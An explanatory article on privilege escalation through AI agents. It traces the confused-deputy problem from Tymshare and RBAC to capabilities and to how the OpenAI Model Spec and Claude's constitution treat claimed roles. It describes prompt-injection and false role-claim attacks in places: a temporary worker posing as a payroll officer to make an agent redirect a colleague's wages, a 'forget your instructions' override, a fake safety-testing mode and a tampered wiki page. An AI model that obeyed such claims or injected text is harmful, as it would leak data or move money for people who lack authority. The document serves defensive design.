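# Role-based exemptions from AI safety policy and privilege escalation through AI agents

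## Roles, permissions and how an AI agent reads its instructions

Many computer systems give people different powers according to their position. A hospital's software may let doctors prescribe drugs but let pharmacists only dispense them. Companies that build AI models have begun to apply the same idea to safety rules. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, normally refuses certain requests, such as requests for help breaking into a computer network. Its developer may relax those refusals for security researchers it has vetted, because testing a network's defences takes much the same knowledge as attacking them. A safety exemption is a relaxation of this kind that applies only to people who hold a given role. A role is a position, such as owner, administrator or vetted researcher, that carries exemptions or permissions.

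Anyone can claim a role, and believing a false claim has more serious consequences now that developers have connected models to tools. An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email, databases or a command line. Someone who impersonates an agent's owner may obtain a file, a payment or a new password, whereas a chatbot could only have given them an answer. Privilege escalation is the security engineering term for a person or program gaining access, or the ability to take an action, that nobody has granted it.

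### Identity and permission

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) has a glossary that is still useful. It defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorizing as granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is a person, organisation or program whose authority a system recognises and can limit. The paper also holds principals accountable for what happens in the system, so the records of a bad transaction should lead back to one.

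They illustrated the point with an airline. A reservation clerk may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the clerk can supply. A boarding clerk may also print the full passenger list for a flight. The airline might withhold that power from reservation clerks so that a police request for the list reaches the right level of management. A reservation clerk's password proves who the clerk is, but the system needs a separate rule to determine whether the clerk may print the list.

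AI agents make it easier to mistake proof of identity for permission to act. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that a service may know which agent sent a request without knowing whether that agent may take the action on behalf of a particular human. The agent can hold a valid token (data used to verify its identity) but lack sufficient authority for the specific action it is attempting.

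### Role-based access control

Administrators once wrote access rules for each person, which was costly and error-prone. *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) described a scheme that attaches permissions to roles and assigns people to those roles. When someone changes jobs, the administrator moves them to a different role, and their permissions change accordingly. Most users in enterprises of 500 or more were using the method by 2010, according to *Role Based Access Control RBAC*, a project page from NIST, the US standards institute where Ferraiolo and Kuhn worked.

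A small invented firm might set up its roles like this:

| Permission | Employee | Payroll officer | IT administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the staff handbook | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the salary file | No | Yes | No |
| Change the bank account for someone's wages | No | Yes | No |
| Reset another person's password | No | No | Yes |

Roles follow the work people do, so a role with broad permissions in one part of a system may have none in another. For example, the IT administrator cannot read salaries.

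Ferraiolo and Kuhn reduced the scheme to three rules. Write AR(s) for the role that user s is currently using, RA(s) for the set of roles that s may use, and TA(r) for the operations open to role r. Then:

- s can carry out an operation only if s has an active role: AR(s) ≠ ∅.
- The active role must be one that s may use: AR(s) ⊆ RA(s).
- s can carry out operation t only if t is open to the active role: t ∈ TA(AR(s)).

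These conditions are all necessary but may not be sufficient, so a system can add further limits. For example, a trainee supervisor might have the supervisor role but lack some of its powers.

The condition AR(s) ⊆ RA(s) is the main safeguard against false role claims. Users may select a role, but the system checks the selection against a list that an administrator keeps, and selecting a role never adds to that list. When someone claims a role in a chat message, there is no such list to check the claim against unless a developer has built one and connected it.

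In their 1992 paper, Ferraiolo and Kuhn attached roles to whole procedures, such as "record a deposit", rather than to raw file access, because bank tellers and accounting supervisors may need the same read and write access to the same files, the tellers to record deposits and the supervisors to make corrections. Giving an agent plain write access to a database removes that distinction. They also discussed payments, where a firm may let one person hold both the role that initiates payments and the role that approves them, provided that nobody approves their own. To enforce this, the system has to check the individual as well as the role. If an agent submits both steps under its own account, the system can't tell whether the same person initiated and approved the payment.

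Saltzer and Schroeder had already set out design principles for how much privilege to grant and when to check it. Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error, and it leaves investigators fewer programs to examine afterwards. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. This is demanding in practice because it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. The common shortcut of remembering an earlier approval and skipping the next check is suspect, because the person's authority may have changed since.

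They also recommended that systems deny access by default and list the conditions that permit it. A mistake in such a list tends to shut out somebody who should get in, and that person complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets somebody in, possibly without anyone noticing.

### One stream of text

In a conventional program, separate code checks the user's role, and nothing the user types into a text box can alter that check. By contrast, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a language model as processing everything in one continuous sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments. The sequence includes system instructions, the user's questions, the earlier conversation, retrieved documents and the model's own reasoning, with labels marking where each part came from.

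OpenAI's (2025) guide to Harmony, the message format of its gpt-oss models, includes a worked example. A system message gives the date and some settings. A developer message then contains an instruction to keep a friendly tone and a list of functions the model may call, including one that looks up the weather. The user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model responds with a short structured message, addressed to the weather function, that names the city, and then stops. The surrounding software runs the function, appends the result under the function's name, and runs the model again on the whole sequence. The model receives the weather report as more text at the end of that sequence.

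OpenAI unfortunately calls these labels "roles", although they have little to do with roles such as payroll officer. A "user" label shows which channel a message came through, but not who the user is or whether there is one. OpenAI (2025) defined the label in the October edition of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, as covering input from end users and, as a catch-all, other data that the model needs. The Model Spec also acknowledges that a model inside another company's application cannot determine whether an end user exists apart from the developer. The labels are only as reliable as the application that sets them. Developers can even send "assistant" messages that the model did not generate.

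The labels also determine which instructions take priority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that this is necessary because OpenAI, developers and users all issue instructions, which can conflict. Harmony puts system messages first, then developer, user, assistant and tool messages. The October 2025 Model Spec was stricter, giving tool results and text quoted by a user no authority by default. A model was to ignore instructions in such material unless a higher-ranking instruction had delegated authority to that material. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values.

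Developers train this kind of ranking into a model, but training does not guarantee that the model will follow it. The model has to tell the parts of the sequence apart and give each its proper weight, and researchers have had to run experiments to find out how well models do this.

Prompt injection, in which a model treats untrusted content as an instruction, exploits this weakness. Untrusted content is text that did not come from a principal entitled to instruct the agent, such as a web page, an incoming email or a customer's support ticket. Ye and colleagues define the attack a little more widely, as low-privilege content usurping the authority of a higher-privilege role, which also covers a chat user who imitates the system's instructions. The difference matters for assigning blame and designing checks, because a chat user is normally entitled to ask for things and is claiming more authority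 than they have, while the writer of a web page was never entitled to ask the agent for anything.

The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the text to the database separately from the command, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that prompt injection has no equivalent cure. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes current defences, such as detecting attempts and training models to prioritise real instructions over similar text in the data, as overlays on a technology that does not inherently separate instructions from data. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the NCSC as saying that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'", and prompt injection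 may never be totally mitigated. The NCSC advised treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a phrase adapted from "confused deputy", an old term for a program that uses its own authority to do something its requester had no permission to do.

The software around the model holds that authority. A model produces text, including the structured text of a tool call, and the host software executes the call with whatever passwords or tokens it has. Surapani and colleagues observe that the person who requested the task, the model that chose the action, the software with the credentials and the service that receives the request may be four separate parties. The service receives valid credentials, but it receives the requester's identity only if somebody has arranged to pass it along.

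### What a role can unlock

Suppose the firm in the table installs an office assistant, an agent that answers staff questions and works with the firm's files and accounts. The firm is the operator, the business or developer that configures a model and deploys it to users. It instructs the model to discuss weaknesses in the firm's network only with IT administrators, and to change wage details only when a payroll officer asks. The assistant's software signs in to the payroll system with a single account that can read and change everything there. A temporary worker, whose own login has only the Employee role, opens a chat with the assistant.

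The worker says they are an IT administrator and asks about a known weakness in the network. If the model accepts the claim, it answers. The claim has then unlocked a safety exemption, which is a change in what the model will say or do. The model alone makes this decision, based only on the worker's claim, and unless the firm runs a separate filter on the output, no one else has a chance to stop the answer.

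Now the worker claims to be a payroll officer and asks the assistant to send a colleague's wages to a different bank account. This time the claim concerns a permission, which governs what the assistant's tools can reach. A well-designed payroll tool would look up the worker's login, find the Employee role and refuse, even if the worker had convinced the model. This firm's tool checks only the assistant's own account, which has unrestricted permissions, so the colleague's wages go to the other bank account. Under least privilege, the assistant would have had only the worker's permissions during the conversation. The tool would also have checked the worker's authority before making the change if the firm had applied complete mediation.

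Reading the salary file involves both kinds of control. Permissions determine whether the software may fetch the file. Once the salaries are in the model's input, only the model's behaviour keeps them from the worker, so the firm needs to make its check before the software opens the file.

Both of the worker's statements were in-band role claims, which are statements of identity or authority inside the text that the model reads. The worker's login was an out-of-band role signal, which is evidence of identity or authority that reaches the system outside that text, such as an account setting or a signed token. An in-band claim takes no effort to make, and the model can judge it only by its plausibility. Someone who mentions being a nurse may well be one, though, and the model can reasonably take such a claim into account where a false one could do little harm. An email in the assistant's inbox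 that is purportedly from an IT administrator is also an in-band claim, but it is weaker than the worker's because its sender may not have a login at the firm.

The two can be hard to tell apart, because software often turns an out-of-band signal into text. The firm's application might look up the worker's login and write "this user has the Employee role" into the system message. The model reads that sentence as it reads any other text, but the worker could not have written it. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec allowed for a similar arrangement, in which some rules could vary with characteristics of the user, such as age, and OpenAI could send those rules in system messages that neither developers nor users could override. Whether such a statement can be trusted depends on who was able to write it and what they checked first.

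An out-of-band signal also has limits. A login shows only that someone had the password, which may have been stolen. The signal must also reach whatever makes the decision. In the invented firm, the worker's true role was on record throughout, but the payroll tool never received it. Organisations have no settled way to pass such information through an agent. NIST (2026) took public comments until April on how to identify, authorize and audit AI agents and how to limit prompt injection.

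## The confused deputy: a compiler that overwrote a billing file

The term "confused deputy" comes from an accident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy described the accident about eleven years later in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), calling his story "nearly true" because he had changed some inessential details.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, in a system directory called SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's engineers also made the compiler collect statistics on which features of the programming language people used and write them to a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to any file in its own directory.

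The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. A customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler requested write access to the file, and the operating system opened it because the compiler had the licence. The debugging output overwrote the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

Each obvious fix had a problem. The compiler could have rejected file names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could have rejected any name in SYSX, but the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote that code, and someone with legitimate access to the directory might want output there. It could have rejected only BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and programmers would have had to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

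Hardy concluded that the output code had been correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler its licence. Someone could have foreseen the problem only by examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. A licence to write only to STAT would have saved the billing records, but a customer could still have named STAT as the output file and destroyed the statistics.

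Tymshare then let programs "switch hats". Before opening a file, the compiler could tell the operating system whether it was using its own authority or the customer's. A request to open BILL under the customer's authority would correctly fail. But other programs soon needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority did not involve files. Hardy saw no obvious way to generalise the method, and the changes spread through the system. By then, the rule for when a program could open a file had grown to fourteen "ands" and "ors".

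### The formal condition

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, reduces the story to a condition with four parts. Let U be the user and D the deputy, and write Priv(U) and Priv(D) for what each has permission to do. A privilege (o, r) is the right to perform operation o on resource r. A confused deputy occurs when:

- U lacks the privilege: (o, r) ∉ Priv(U).
- D has it: (o, r) ∈ Priv(D).
- U sends D a request.
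- As a consequence of the request, D performs o on r.

At Tymshare, U was the customer, D was the compiler, o was writing and r was the billing file, BILL. The condition does not depend on whether the customer meant harm.

Read literally, it also covers the compiler's ordinary work. When a customer ran the compiler, it used its own permission to write to STAT, which the customer had no right to do. Gallo therefore adds a test of whether the request specified the target and whether the requester was entitled to cause the action. Customers don't specify STAT, so writing statistics there counts as the compiler's own housekeeping. A payment service that moves a shopper's money also passes the test, because the shopper is entitled to cause that payment despite having no direct access to the banking system. The request naming BILL fails because the customer specified the file and had no right to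 cause any change to it.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), link the compiler's mistake to ambient authority, defined as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a door that opens by itself for anyone with the right to enter. The compiler named the file it wanted but could not specify which of its permissions to use, and the operating system accepted any permission that allowed the access. The invented firm's payroll tool has the same flaw because it checked only the assistant's own account.

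Miller and colleagues simplify the story so that the compiler writes the billing records itself. In that version, removing its access to BILL would stop it from doing its job. Least privilege reduces the damage a confused deputy can do, but a deputy by definition needs some authority that its users lack.

### Capabilities

A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants the right to use it. Under Hardy's preferred solution, the compiler holds a capability for STAT and uses it whenever it records statistics. A customer who wants debugging output supplies a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. The customer has no capability for BILL or STAT and so can't direct output to either file, and the compiler needs no code to check for sensitive names.

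Most systems instead use access control lists, where each file has a list of who may use it and programs refer to the file by a name that anyone can type. According to Miller and colleagues, confused deputies are likely wherever a system passes names and permissions separately and later recombines them. At Tymshare, the customer supplied the file name, while permission to write to the file came from the licence. With a capability, nobody can refer to a resource without also having authority over it.

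Miller and colleagues argue that an owner can share access through an intermediary and later revoke it, in reply to critics who said that nobody could take a capability back. If Alice wants to give Bob temporary use of a file, she gives him a capability for a small forwarding program that passes his requests to the file. When she switches the forwarder off, Bob still has his capability, but neither it nor any copy he has shared gives access to the file. Bob can pass copies only to people or programs that he already has a capability to reach, so a designer can limit how far access spreads.

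Hardy had feared that all these references would fill the computer's storage, but his capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, because capabilities replaced so many other mechanisms. He warned that some systems had added capabilities to traditional access controls and ended up with the disadvantages of both. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to add capabilities to a company's existing email, databases and payroll software.

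### Rights that all callers share

Java, a programming language that early web browsers used to run code from strangers, limited what a program could do according to who had called it. Wallach and Felten (1998), in *Understanding Java Stack Inspection*, describe the method. A running program keeps a stack, which is a list of the procedures now in progress, from the newest back to the one that started everything. Before a procedure opens a protected file, Java works back through the stack and applies these rules to each entry:

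- If local policy forbids that procedure's code to use the file, Java refuses.
- If the procedure has explicitly enabled its privilege for the file, Java allows the access and stops searching.
- If the procedure has explicitly disabled that privilege, Java refuses.
- Otherwise, Java moves to the next older procedure.

When the search reached the end of the stack without a decision, Netscape's version refused access, while the Sun and Microsoft versions allowed it. Under the Sun and Microsoft rule, a program that enables no privileges can do only what every caller on the stack may do.

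Java attached permissions to the signers of code, but the method also works for the compiler if the customer counts as the oldest entry on the stack. When the compiler tries to open BILL, its own licence covers the file, so the search moves on to the customer. The customer has no permission, and the system refuses. To record statistics, the compiler enables its privilege immediately before writing to STAT, so the search stops before reaching the customer. The programmer has to place that step carefully, because if the compiler enabled its privilege for all of SYSX at the start and left it on, a customer could overwrite BILL again.

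The stack also records only the calls still in progress. If untrusted code stores a value and then finishes, its entry disappears, and trusted code that later uses the value can pass inspection.

Java has since abandoned the method. *JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley) proposed permanently disabling the Security Manager, the component that enforced these checks. More than 1,000 methods in Java's libraries had to check for permission, and more than 1,200 had to raise their own privileges. Even the method that returns the current time had to raise its privileges, because it reads a time-zone file that the calling application might not have permission to open. That file corresponds to STAT in the compiler example. Few applications ever turned the Security Manager on, and most of those that did granted every permission to their code. The project adopted the change in November 2024 (Mullan, 2024, *Integrated*).

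This history shows that a sound rule can fail because it creates too much work. Library authors had to maintain thousands of checks for a feature that hardly anyone used.

### Stating whom the deputy acts for

The compiler's problem also arises between companies on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, because customers often let outside firms into their accounts. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* gives the example of a firm, Example Corp, that monitors spending for many customers, two of which we can call Ash and Birch. Ash creates a role (here, a set of permissions that an approved outsider can use temporarily) in its AWS account and tells Example Corp the role's name. Birch learns or guesses the name, which is not secret, and gives it to Example Corp as if the role belonged to Birch. Example Corp then uses its legitimate access to Ash's account on Birch's behalf.

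AWS's remedy is an identifier called the external ID. Example Corp assigns a different one to each customer, say 12345 to Ash and 67890 to Birch. Ash adds a condition to its role so that AWS accepts only requests carrying 12345. Example Corp includes the customer's ID in each request it makes for that customer. If Birch supplies the name of Ash's role, the request carries 67890, so AWS refuses it.

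Anyone with permission to view the role can see the external ID, so it is not a password. AWS describes its purpose as stating the circumstances in which the outside firm is acting. It works because Birch cannot control which ID Example Corp sends, so Example Corp must generate the IDs itself. Praetorian, a security company, warned that the protection fails when any user of the outside firm's website can create or change the ID. It surveyed 90 vendors, and 37% had not implemented the external ID correctly, according to FireMon's *Advanced Techniques for Defending AWS ExternalID and Cross-Account AssumeRole Access*.

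Customers can also mistakenly leave the condition out of the role. AWS advises vendors to try using each new role without the correct ID and, if they can use it, to wait until the customer has fixed the role before storing its name.

Tymshare's hat-switching served a similar purpose inside one computer. Under the AWS approach, the compiler would attach the customer's account number to its request to open BILL, and the operating system would refuse because that account had no rights over the file. When opening STAT, the compiler would state that it was acting for Tymshare. Both systems rely on the deputy to keep track of whose work it is doing. Signed delegation, in which a request carries cryptographic proof of who granted the authority, relies less on the deputy.

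### Whether capabilities solve the problem

Miller and colleagues wrote that an attacker cannot designate a forbidden resource if designation and authority are inseparable. This is a narrower claim than the common one that capabilities make confused deputies impossible. They also acknowledged that no security model can stop people from writing bad programs, and that removing ambient authority does not guarantee safety. A deputy that holds several capabilities and tries each one until the request succeeds can still use one that came from the wrong person.

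Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), tested the broader claim mathematically. They offered what they believed was the first formal definition of a program that is free from these attacks. It starts from the set of resources that an attacker wants to change. The program is safe if every resource in the set meets at least one of these conditions:

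- Its final contents are the same whatever the attacker does.
- The attacker could have written those final contents directly.

A simplified version of the compiler fails this test without capabilities, because the customer can choose BILL as the output file and affect its contents. It passes when capabilities are added, because the customer can then choose only files they may already write to.

Rajani and colleagues then constructed attacks that capabilities do not stop. In one, the deputy always writes to the same protected file, but it copies the contents from a place the attacker can edit. They compare this to SQL injection, with the web server as the deputy. In another, the deputy writes either 41 or 42 to a protected file, depending on a yes-or-no value that the attacker controls. In both attacks, the deputy uses the right capability on the right file, but the attacker still determines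 what it writes.

They also proved that capabilities are enough when neither the deputy's code nor the computer's initial memory contains a capability for anything that the attacker wants to change and cannot write to directly. They say this restriction makes the programming language useless for almost all practical purposes. For example, the compiler could not hold its capability for STAT if an attacker wanted to corrupt the statistics.

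Their alternative is to track provenance, a record of where information came from and who could have influenced it. The system labels each value by the least trusted source behind it and blocks writes of that value to any resource whose owner ranks above that source. A version with less overhead tracks only data that the program copies. The full version also tracks influence through decisions, such as the choice between 41 and 42.

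| What the attacker controls | Capabilities | Tracking copied data | Tracking all influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which file the deputy writes to | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| What the deputy writes to a fixed file | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Which of two fixed values the deputy writes | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped |

Full tracking prevents every attack that meets their definition, without restricting what the deputy may hold, but it slows programs and blocks some harmless ones. CaMeL and Conflux, two recent designs for AI agents, reuse capabilities and provenance tracking.

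Even full tracking needs exceptions. In the version where the compiler writes the bills, a customer may owe more for a longer program, so the customer must have some influence over BILL. Rajani and colleagues let the programmer mark such a step as "endorsed", which exempts it from the definition. Their proof does not establish that an endorsed step produces only correct bills.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a confused deputy. A defender of capabilities could describe the copied-contents attack as a failure to check input, and Gallo's added test supports that reading, since the attacker did not choose the target. But the broader definition is more useful for judging an agent's safety, because an attacker who cannot redirect a payment may still be able to change its amount.

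Research on agents has found a similar limit on preventing leaks. *DelegateGuard* (2026) presents a capability system for agents that pass tasks to one another. It proves that capabilities can contain leaks to external destinations but cannot prevent every leak. If a destination is both authorised and visible to outsiders, no monitor that ignores the content and quantity of messages can stop an agent from leaking information there. For instance, an agent with permission to post on a public page could post a secret on it. The paper proposes combining capabilities with content monitoring and rules for what information may be released.

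### How an AI agent differs from the compiler

Tymshare's engineers could read the compiler's code and find the step that wrote the debugging file. An agent has no equivalent step that decides whether to follow a request. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write an agent's choice of action as:

aₜ ~ f(· | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ)

Here aₜ is the action at step t, f is the language model, p is the user's prompt, Trₜ₋₁ is the record of earlier actions and their results, and Mₜ is the agent's stored memory. The symbol ~ means the agent samples the action from a probability distribution over possible actions. The same inputs can therefore lead to a refusal on one run and a harmful action on the next, so a refusal in testing does not prove that the agent will refuse next time.

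The compiler took a file name from the customer who ran it, in a place meant for file names, whereas an agent may find a request in an email that it opened for information. Surapani and colleagues point out that an inbox is both something the agent needs permission to read and a possible source of hostile instructions. They recommend keeping one record of who passed authority to whom and another of where content came from, and checking both whenever the agent calls a tool.

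This makes it hard to establish the last part of the formal condition, that the deputy acted because of the request. If an agent deletes a file after reading a user's message and six web pages, any of the seven may have prompted the deletion. Siu and colleagues define a function that would identify which input the agent followed, but they present it as a theoretical requirement that may be impossible to implement perfectly. The function would have to work this out from the inside of a neural network, which does not record it explicitly.

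Checks outside the model can still limit the harm. Gallo proposes limiting every later step to the authority in the original request. If a user authorises an agent only to summarise a document, an instruction hidden in that document cannot lead to an authorised deletion, even if the model tries to carry it out. Gallo leaves to future work the case where a manipulated agent might treat the deletion as its own initiative, separate from the user's request, and use its own permissions. The compiler's hat-switching also relied on the deputy to choose which authority to use, but a programmer had fixed that choice in advance.

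In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, writes that some risk remains after such checks, and that a system that cannot tolerate it may be a poor use for a language model. He recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, an assistant reading email from strangers would have no access to the payroll system.

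This is close to the rule in stack inspection, with whoever wrote each piece of text in place of a calling procedure. But a procedure leaves the stack when it finishes, whereas an email stays in the model's input after the agent has read it, so the restriction has to last as long as the email can influence what the agent does.

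## Model rules that change with a stated role

Checks like those at Tymshare and AWS limit what software can do on someone's behalf, but whether a language model agrees to a request depends on how its developer trained it. Two developers have published the rules they train their models to follow. These are OpenAI's Model Spec and a document that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls a constitution. Both cover whose instructions a model should follow and how a person's role can change what the model will do. Both companies admit that their models sometimes depart from these rules, and researchers have run experiments to measure how often.

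### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI assigns a level of authority to every rule in the Model Spec and to every message in a conversation. OpenAI described the levels this way in the October 2025 edition:

| Level | Source of the instructions | Who can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec and its detailed policies | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI, in the Model Spec or a system message | OpenAI |
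| Developer | The developer, or defaults in the Model Spec | OpenAI; developers can change the defaults |
| User | The end user, or defaults in the Model Spec | OpenAI and developers; users can change the defaults |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Model Spec | Developers and users, even by implication |
| No authority | Tool results, quoted text, the model's own earlier messages | The model ignores these unless a higher level delegates authority to them |

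Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the 29 October 2026 edition with an earlier one and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. Root rules still come only from the Model Spec. In 2025 OpenAI described them as mostly prohibitions on contributing to catastrophes, physically harming people, breaking the law or undermining the chain of command. According to Mowshowitz, the new edition puts more emphasis on the prohibitions on exposing private information and breaking the law.

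A rule's level determines who can relax it. Users have to ask explicitly before the model drops a user-level default, but context alone can override a guideline. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. Neither users nor developers can lift a root rule.

When instructions conflict, the model should first collect every instruction in OpenAI's Model Spec and in the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages, and give each one the level of the section or message that contains it. It should then discard any instruction that conflicts with a higher-level one, that a later message at the same level has replaced, or that looks like a mistake. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up a maths tutor that may give hints but not solutions, and a student tells it to forget its instructions and solve the problem.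 The tutor should keep giving hints, because the student's message ranks below the developer's.

This procedure ranks an instruction by the channel it arrived through, so claiming a role in a message can't raise the sender's rank. If the student had claimed to be the developer of the tutoring app, the request would still have had user rank because the claim would have arrived in a user message.

A stated role can still change how the model interprets a request. OpenAI asks the model to consider context and to assume good intentions where the rules don't require a refusal, so what people say about themselves counts as evidence of what they want. The first edition of the Model Spec, from May 2024, included an example in which a shopkeeper who wants to stop shoplifters asks how they operate. The model was supposed to answer, even though a shoplifter could tell the same story. OpenAI reasoned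 that users who mislead the model are responsible for what they do with the answer, and that the company could take action against their accounts.

Another example, from October 2025, is closer to a safety exemption. A system message, which only OpenAI can send, puts the model into a "safety testing mode" and tells it to ignore all safety policies. A user then requests content that a root rule prohibits. The model should still refuse. OpenAI acknowledges that models without these limits are useful for safety testing, but it wants the models it deploys publicly to follow the Model Spec. No message can grant an exemption from a root rule, so a researcher who needs one has to use a different model.

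### Instructions that users pass along

A user can give authority to quoted text or a tool result. In an example from the October 2025 edition, a user asks the model to carry out the IT department's instructions on a company wiki page. Somebody has tampered with the page and added instructions that would weaken the security of the company's accounts. The model should point out the suspicious instructions and ask the user to confirm them before it changes anything.

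The user in this example was entitled to delegate and did so, but delegating to a page gave authority to everyone who could edit it. OpenAI's general rule is that the model should ask before taking a potentially costly action if it is unclear where an instruction came from. This works only if the model notices a problem, and it might not question a plausible change made by an intruder, such as a new address for sending reports.

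OpenAI also wanted agents to work within an agreed scope, which covers the tools they may use, what they may spend and when they must stop. It compared this to least privilege and capability-based security. An agent that hands work to other agents must hold them to the same scope. Some activities, including hacking, are off limits unless an applicable instruction explicitly authorises them.

According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 edition adds a related rule that the model should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden task or acting indirectly. Without such a rule, an agent barred from the payroll system could ask a second agent with access to make a change there, which would turn the second agent into a confused deputy.

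OpenAI also moved the principle of controlling side effects, such as deleted files or unplanned spending, from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly waive it. Mowshowitz regretted the change, but also reported an assessment by Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it made no practical difference because users could already authorise such effects. OpenAI kept one part at root level, under which the model should treat its side effects as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even when the task is described as a simulation or shows signs of being one.

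A new part of the 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec deals with memories and other context. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German trade site, preferences that a model has inferred may never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. The model should keep what users have said separate from what it has concluded about them. Suppose an assistant has inferred from months of conversation that a user works in network security. If the developer has told it not to discuss network weaknesses, that inference doesn't lift the restriction. Storing a job title that a user typed doesn't verify it either.

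KIberblick describes an agent that pays invoices automatically but asks before paying when a supplier's bank details change. This would stop many frauds, provided the agent asks the right person. In the invented firm, a temporary worker posed as a payroll officer to redirect a colleague's wages. If the assistant had asked the worker for confirmation, the worker would have given it immediately. The assistant needed to ask the colleague or a real payroll officer, through a channel the worker didn't control.

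### Operators, users and occupations in Claude's constitution

Anthropic published its constitution on 22 January 2026. The accompanying announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), describes the document as a crucial part of training that directly shapes the model's behaviour. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. The constitution therefore leaves more to the model's judgement when someone claims a role.

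Anthropic's guidance for Claude recognises three kinds of principal, Anthropic, operators and users, and says Claude should generally trust them in that order. The order isn't strict, because an operator that gives clearly harmful instructions loses trust, and users have some protections that no operator can remove. For example, an operator may forbid Claude to discuss a subject, but Claude should still tell users that it can't help with it, so that they can look elsewhere.

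A principal's role depends on its position in the conversation. Whoever writes the system prompt is the operator, and whoever types into the chat is a user. The system prompt contains standing instructions and corresponds to OpenAI's developer messages. The same person may be both operator and user. An Anthropic employee who opens an ordinary chat is treated as a user.

Claude should treat an operator much as an employee treats a reasonably trusted employer. It should follow an unusual instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, whether or not the operator gives one. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt the operator gets, and some instructions are so harmful that no explanation justifies them. Users get somewhat less latitude by default. Claude should treat them as reasonably trusted adult members of the public using the operator's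 product.

Within Anthropic's limits, operators can loosen or tighten Claude's default behaviour and decide how far users may adjust it. They can give users as much trust as they have themselves, but no more. For example, a company could tell Claude to believe what staff say about their jobs, and Claude would then answer questions about network weaknesses from a user who claims to be an IT administrator. The company could also tell Claude to treat everyone as an anonymous member of the public. An operator can also divide authority among users, so that one directs a project's design and another controls its resources.

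This is proper delegation, since no one passes on more authority than they hold. But the operator may vouch for its users without having checked anything. A hospital that gives logins only to clinical staff could write the same sentence in its system prompt as a public website that invites anyone to say they are a nurse, and Claude would see no difference between them.

In the constitution's medical example, Claude might give more latitude to someone asking about maximum medication doses if it has good evidence that the person is a doctor, while remembering that people pose as doctors to get around a model's safeguards. A system prompt for an intensive care tool would be fairly good evidence, because the person asking could not have written it. A user's unsupported statement in a general chatbot would be much weaker evidence, though a detailed clinical question might support it somewhat.

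Claude should also examine requests to loosen its behaviour more closely than requests to tighten it, because a false claim of authority can do more harm when it loosens them. Suppose a chat message purportedly from the operator asks Claude to avoid swearing. If the message is fake, the user has only made the conversation more polite, which any user may do. But acting on a fake message that asks Claude to discuss how to break into a network could harm someone outside the conversation. Claude can therefore agree not to swear without knowing who sent the request, but it needs the operator's authority to discuss the break-in. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to deny access by default rests on a similar asymmetry.

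Tightening a model's rules can still cause harm. Someone who persuaded a hospital's assistant to withhold dosing information from everyone could hurt patients. The asymmetry between tightening and loosening rules holds best when a restriction affects only the person who asked for it.

Claude should be especially suspicious of unverified messages that claim to be from Anthropic. Anthropic is the most trusted principal, so impersonating it is the most useful to an attacker, and the company doesn't normally step into conversations. Even if a request really is from Anthropic, Claude may refuse to do something seriously unethical, and a short list of absolute prohibitions applies no matter who is asking.

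Instructions from people and documents outside the three groups of principals have no authority over Claude. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should treat those instructions as information about the email and decide what to do based on the user's request. OpenAI takes the same position on quoted text.

Anthropic and OpenAI also handle specialised exemptions in similar ways. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* covers its general-access models, but the company has also built some specialised models that don't fully fit it. As with OpenAI's unrestricted testing models, somebody decides in advance who may use them, so the model doesn't have to judge each user's claim about their role during the conversation.

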